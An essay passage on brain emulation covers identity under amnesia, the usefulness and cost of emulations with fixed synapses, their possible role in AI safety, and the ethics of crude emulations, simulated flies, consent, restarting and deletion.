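In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is a set of psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. An emulation with accurate but fixed synapses would have many such links to the person's life before the scan, but hardly any between one afternoon and the next. If it decided to apologise to its sister, it would have to do so within minutes, before it forgot.

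If operators ran the emulation for a year in five-minute sessions, each starting from the state at the scan, it would go through 105,120 sessions and remember none of the earlier ones. On Parfit's account, this is closer to surviving for five minutes many times than to surviving for a year.

Amnesia doesn't end a person's life, though, and nobody treated Molaison as if he had died in 1953. If the emulation is conscious and has the person's character and past, many relatives would probably regard it as the same person with a severe disability. Whether they would be right also depends on whether a copy can be the original, which better biology wouldn't settle.

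For someone who hopes to live on, the scan is more valuable than the first emulation built from it. If a crude emulation can answer sealed questions about private memories, the scan must contain those memories. The scan's owners could then stop running the emulation and keep the data until someone can build a better emulation. This would work only if the scan had recorded the molecular details required for the better emulation.

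### An expert who cannot learn

In 2023, Byrnes argued that emulations wouldn't be good for much if they couldn't master new subjects over weeks and months. He wrote that an emulation of the string theorist Edward Witten without lasting plasticity would be far better at string theory than GPT-4, then a leading AI model, but wouldn't write groundbreaking papers as Witten does, because it couldn't build on what it had newly learned. He added that many such emulations could monitor the internet, but GPT-4 could do that too.

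Davidad has often said that uploads made by any process he knows of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. He thinks they might still be useful if people can divide a hard problem into small pieces, each of which someone can solve without knowing about the rest. This idea is called *factored cognition*, and he is very uncertain whether it works.

Some expert work already comes in small pieces, such as checking one step of a proof or reading one X-ray. Operators could start every copy of an emulation from the same rested, alert state, so the thousandth X-ray would get as much attention as the first. A thousand copies could also read a thousand X-rays at once.

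Copies are less useful as a check on one another. If three different experts are each right 80 percent of the time and make independent mistakes, a majority vote is right about 90 percent of the time. Three copies of one expert have the same training and misconceptions, so a vote among them may be hardly better than one opinion.

Written notes let a copy take on somewhat longer tasks. Suppose it can keep track of what it is doing for five minutes and reads 250 words a minute. Reading 250 words of background for the next step would leave it four minutes to work, and reading 1,250 words would leave it none. Good notes can shorten the background, but they can't easily replace what a researcher picks up in a month on a new problem, such as a feel for which approaches will fail. A copy could reread a new theorem in its notes every morning and still never become fluent in using it.

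Byrnes is therefore probably right about research that builds on its own discoveries, but his claim is too broad for work made up of short, separate tasks. AI is taking over that work too. In 2023, a commenter debating this with him chose the International Mathematical Olympiad as a test because GPT-4 couldn't solve its problems. In 2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores.

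### Hanson's economy of copies

The economist Robin Hanson gives emulations a much larger role in *The Age of Em* (2016). He imagines an economy run by vast numbers of copies of fewer than a thousand unusually productive people. Competition among the copies pushes their wages down to roughly the cost of running them. A typical copy thinks about a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles in size about every month. Many workers are "spurs", copies made to do a few hours' work and then end or retire.

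Hanson assumes that emulations would behave very nearly as their originals would, including learning on the job. His emulations train for years, become more skilled, and eventually grow too inflexible to keep up. In Sandberg and Bostrom's ranking, these are individual emulations that can also fill a human social role.

An emulation with fixed synapses could do only the short tasks that Hanson assigns to spurs, and it would do them less well. Hanson's spurs split off from a worker who keeps learning, so today's spur knows what happened yesterday, but every copy of an expert with fixed synapses starts with the knowledge in the original scan. If a tenth of what the job requires changes each year, 59 percent of that knowledge is still current after five years. To update it, the employer would have to scan another expert, which destroys that expert's brain.

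Hanson's economy also needs much better hardware. A 2026 memo on emulation and AI estimates that one real-time human emulation would need about 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors or their equivalent, at about $40,000 an hour. Its author expects a top speed of about five times real time, because the processors have to exchange results after every tenth of a millisecond of brain time. An hour of the emulation's work would therefore cost between $8,000 and $40,000, depending on its speed, compared with about $200 for a senior human professional. These figures are rough, and the author worked them out with the help of an AI model, but the costs would have to be overestimated by a factor of 40 for emulated labour to be as cheap as human labour.

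### Emulations and the arrival of advanced AI

The memo is mainly about whether emulations could make developing advanced AI safer. Some people have proposed copying trusted researchers and running the copies quickly while AI companies and governments make their most dangerous decisions. Others would gradually enhance an emulated person until it was superintelligent, in the hope that it would keep human values, or study an emulation as a working example of those values.

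The memo's author doubts that emulations would arrive in time. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation, and the memo's author expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within 20 years and probably within five to ten. The author thinks a human emulation would probably take at least another year even with AGI's help, because laboratory neurons need one to three months to mature before anyone can measure how they learn, technicians have to prepare and image the tissue, and builders would want a working mouse emulation first. By then, AI would do most intellectual work far more cheaply. A copied researcher might also be unreliable, since small errors in the rules of plasticity could produce someone "effectively drunk or insane".

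The argument depends heavily on when AGI arrives. If governments agreed to halt AI development, emulation research would have more time. The author puts the chance of such a halt, in a world where emulations would also be useful, at about 1 percent, but this figure is a guess based on other guesses.

Another essay argues that emulation research would do harm before it did any good. The reasoning has three steps:

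1. Researchers can't go straight from no emulation to a complete human one. They will first produce partial emulations, such as a mouse cortex that learns, or an accurate model of how a single neuron changes over weeks.
2. If a partial emulation captures part of what makes brains intelligent, AI developers can take it, enlarge it and train it further.
3. The resulting AI would have some of the brain's abilities without the rest of a human mind, so nobody could count on it to have human values.

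On this view, the research is harmful until it succeeds completely. Using machine learning to fill gaps in the biology makes the harm worse, because a rule that makes a model more capable is easier to find than the rule human brains use. The result might resemble a person for 30 seconds and then become steadily more alien. A secret project could avoid the leak in principle, but the essay's author thinks the work is too large to keep secret.

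One critic replied that AI companies are already making rapid progress without help from the brain. The author answered that partial emulations would matter most during a pause in AI development, when developers could use them to get around it.

Byrnes accepts the argument against projects that aim at complete human emulations, but he defends mapping connectomes. He thinks a complete map of the cortex, where most learning happens, would add little for AI developers because the cortex has already been studied so much. A connectome is also a snapshot, which might reveal what an animal knows but not how it works out something new. He expects maps to be more helpful for understanding the innate drives behind human kindness. These drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, mostly outside the cortex, and he says researchers characterise only about ten of the groups a year.

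By his reasoning, an emulation with fixed synapses is the least useful and least dangerous kind. It contains what someone had learned but can't learn more, and the ability to learn is what AI developers would want from it. The danger would grow once builders found plasticity rules that work.

### Whether a crude emulation could suffer

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy, under which researchers should assume that an emulated animal could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. If an experiment on a living mouse would require painkillers, so would the same experiment on an emulated one. Sandberg doesn't claim that emulated mice feel pain. The reason for caution is that carelessness might hurt a great many animals, which would be worse than researchers losing some time to unnecessary care.

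His rule is easiest to apply to an accurate emulation. A crude one differs from the animal, and philosophers disagree about which differences matter to experience.

Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it and what it causes. Injury causes pain, for example, and pain draws attention, makes an animal withdraw and teaches it to avoid the cause. An emulation with fixed synapses could have a state that fits this description except for the learning. Since people with severe amnesia feel pain, the ability to form lasting memories can't be essential to pain. The effect of missing modulators is harder to judge, because modulators help determine how urgent or unpleasant a signal is.

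Even someone who accepts David Chalmers's argument for functionalism in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995) can doubt that a crude emulation is conscious. Chalmers imagines surgeons replacing a person's neurons one at a time with chips that respond exactly as the neurons did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If experience faded during the process, the person would keep sincerely describing vivid colours and pains that had almost gone, which Chalmers finds implausible. The argument applies only to replacements that respond exactly as real neurons do, which crude model neurons don't.

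On biological views, experience depends on living tissue. John Searle pointed out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet, and he thought a simulated brain would likewise have no experiences. The neuroscientist Anil Seth links consciousness to how living bodies regulate themselves. If either is right, adding serotonin or cortisol to the program makes no moral difference, because the simulated chemicals are only numbers. Supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's physical structure, think the hardware matters most. They might deny that an ordinary processor is conscious but be less sure about a neuromorphic chip running the same model.

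*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* argues that only psychological and social properties directly affect moral status. On that view, being made of silicon matters only if it changes what a mind can feel, think or do.

An emulation with pain pathways but no neuropeptides might feel more pain than the original person would, because the brain's own opioids, such as endorphins, are neuropeptides that dampen pain. When Levine, Gordon and Fields (1978) gave an opioid-blocking drug to dental patients who had responded to a placebo, the patients' pain increased. Morphine wouldn't help the emulation, because it would have no receptors for the drug, but operators could silence the neurons that carry pain signals.

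An emulation might also suffer without showing it. The Californians whose dopamine neurons MPTP had destroyed could hardly move or speak but remained conscious. An emulation without dopamine might be conscious but unable to complain, so operators shouldn't take its silence as evidence that it feels nothing.

Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature. An emulation with its modulators fixed in a combination no living brain has had could develop such a disorder, and psychiatrists would have no earlier patients to learn from. Linssen and Koene also expect companies to sell cheaper and more expensive versions of emulation, so poorer people might have to live with impairments that others could pay to avoid. They suggest a legal minimum for fidelity and think operators could be liable for damage caused by running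 someone at too low a fidelity.

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger objects to creating such minds at all. In *Being No One* (2003), he compared the first conscious machines to infants deliberately engineered to have severe cognitive impairments. Their makers would learn from their defects, and nobody would represent the machines' interests.

### The dispute over simulated flies

After Eon's announcement in March 2026, Braathen (2026), in *Trym Braathen's Quick takes*, asked whether the virtual fly deserved moral consideration. He understood that Eon had fully copied the brain, so he thought the fly should in theory feel pleasure and pain. He also asked whether people could improve the world by running millions of simulated flies in ideal conditions. The first commenter leaned towards yes on moral consideration, and added that replacing billions of laboratory flies with simulations could be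 a big gain for animal welfare, but became much less confident after reading Eon's own list of what the model lacks.

The argument revived in September, when programmers connected the male fly's connectome to video games. Leong describes the Doom project's pulses to two dopamine cells as punishment for mistakes, and one Reddit user worried that people were torturing a virtual fly. Mineault answered flatly that nobody had uploaded a fly, that virtual fly brains aren't conscious, and that no torture was taking place. His explanation strongly supports the first claim but supports the second less well, because a network could fail to form a complete loop from sensation to movement and still have some experience. He is still very probably right, because these models have very few of the features that anyone associates with pain. The two cells are linked to punishment in living flies, but stimulating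 them in a model need not hurt anything.

Webb (2026), in *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*, agrees that the connectome is unlikely to be sentient but thinks people should still treat it with respect, because it came from a living animal and there is a small chance that later sentient software will descend from it. He also worries that people who get used to treating a fly's brain as a toy may treat a cat's or a baby's the same way. He doesn't want the experiments to stop, and notes that laboratories have bred and killed countless living flies. His concern about habits would stand even if Mineault is right about every current model.

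Sandberg's principle is a good reason not to send pain signals into a fly model unnecessarily, since the possibility that the model can suffer is enough to justify a precaution that takes almost no effort. It gives much weaker support to Braathen's proposal, because spending money on millions of happy simulated flies requires good evidence that they can be happy.

### Agreeing to be copied badly

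The first people to be emulated couldn't ask earlier patients how they fared, as someone considering an operation can, and they would learn little from animal tests about how it feels to be a crude copy. If the scan destroys the brain, the person who consented is also no longer there to live with the result, and a copy that remembers consenting does so instead.

Commenters on davidad's dialogue disagreed about who would volunteer. One expected only unusual people and possible fanatics. Others pointed to astronauts and dying people, and one said they would probably volunteer if cancer left them only a few weeks to live. A dying person has less to lose from the scan, but the copy could exist for much longer than a few weeks, and its suffering would matter just as much.

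Participants in medical research can normally withdraw at any time. An emulation without lasting memory could ask to stop, but after a restart it would have forgotten asking. Its operators could also start every copy from a moment when the person felt unusually willing, such as the minute after signing, so that each one began by agreeing. In *Lena* (2021), a short story by qntm, companies put countless copies of the first emulated man to work. The original man comes to regard the upload as the worst mistake of his life and wants every copy deleted.

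A volunteer could try to prevent this by leaving instructions that limit the number of copies, set a final date and name a guardian who can stop every run. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient with dementia seems content but had earlier asked not to be kept alive in that condition. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that the earlier wishes should prevail, while the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser gave more weight to the patient's present interests. If an emulation is in distress, its present interests should surely override any earlier promise to keep working. The decision is harder when an emulation is content but has passed its final date.

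In *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Chomanski argues that protecting emulations depends more on designing institutions than on individual ethics. This applies especially to crude emulations, which can't remember how anyone has treated them and so can't build up a complaint. An outside body would have to keep records for them. Linssen and Koene suggest giving emulated people legal ownership of the hardware they run on, much as people own their bodies. That would protect an emulation with amnesia only if a guardian could exercise those rights for it.

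Operators would also control how fast the emulation ran. An older Gizmodo article raises the question of whether a human emulation has a right to run in real time, so that it can deal properly with people outside. At the Fudan model's best speed, 65 times slower than real time, a friend's one-hour visit would last 55 seconds for the emulation.

### Restarting and deleting

In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explains that death is usually bad because it may involve suffering and because it irreversibly ends a person's experience and identity. An emulation could go through what he calls a partial death, in which its operators restore it from a backup and it loses only the memories formed since that backup. How much it loses depends on how well it can learn. If an emulation with working plasticity is restored from a year-old backup, it loses a year of memories and any other changes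 from that time. If its synapses are fixed, it loses only its current train of thought.

Restarting an emulation erases its memory of suffering but doesn't undo the suffering. A patient who was awake and in pain during surgery would still have been in pain even if a drug later erased the memory. If an emulation is distressed for five minutes after each start, starting it 1,000 times produces about 83 hours of distress, although no copy remembers more than five minutes. Operators who restart an emulation whenever it complains also destroy evidence that something is wrong.

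Deleting one copy of an emulation is different from deleting the last one. Cision's *Can software suffer?*, a summary of Sandberg's paper, raises the question of what happens if someone "kills" one version and leaves others running. If the deleted copy had never formed memories of its own, the others still have everything except its last few minutes. Deleting the last copy and the scan would end any chance of a better emulation. Storing the data without running it harms no one if a paused program feels nothing, but someone could steal the data and run it.

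Linssen and Koene imagine a suffering emulation asking its operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups, which they compare to euthanasia. Many laws on assisted dying require a patient to repeat the request after several days, to show that the wish is settled. A crude emulation that could not form lasting memories could make the request every morning for a year without remembering that it had asked before.
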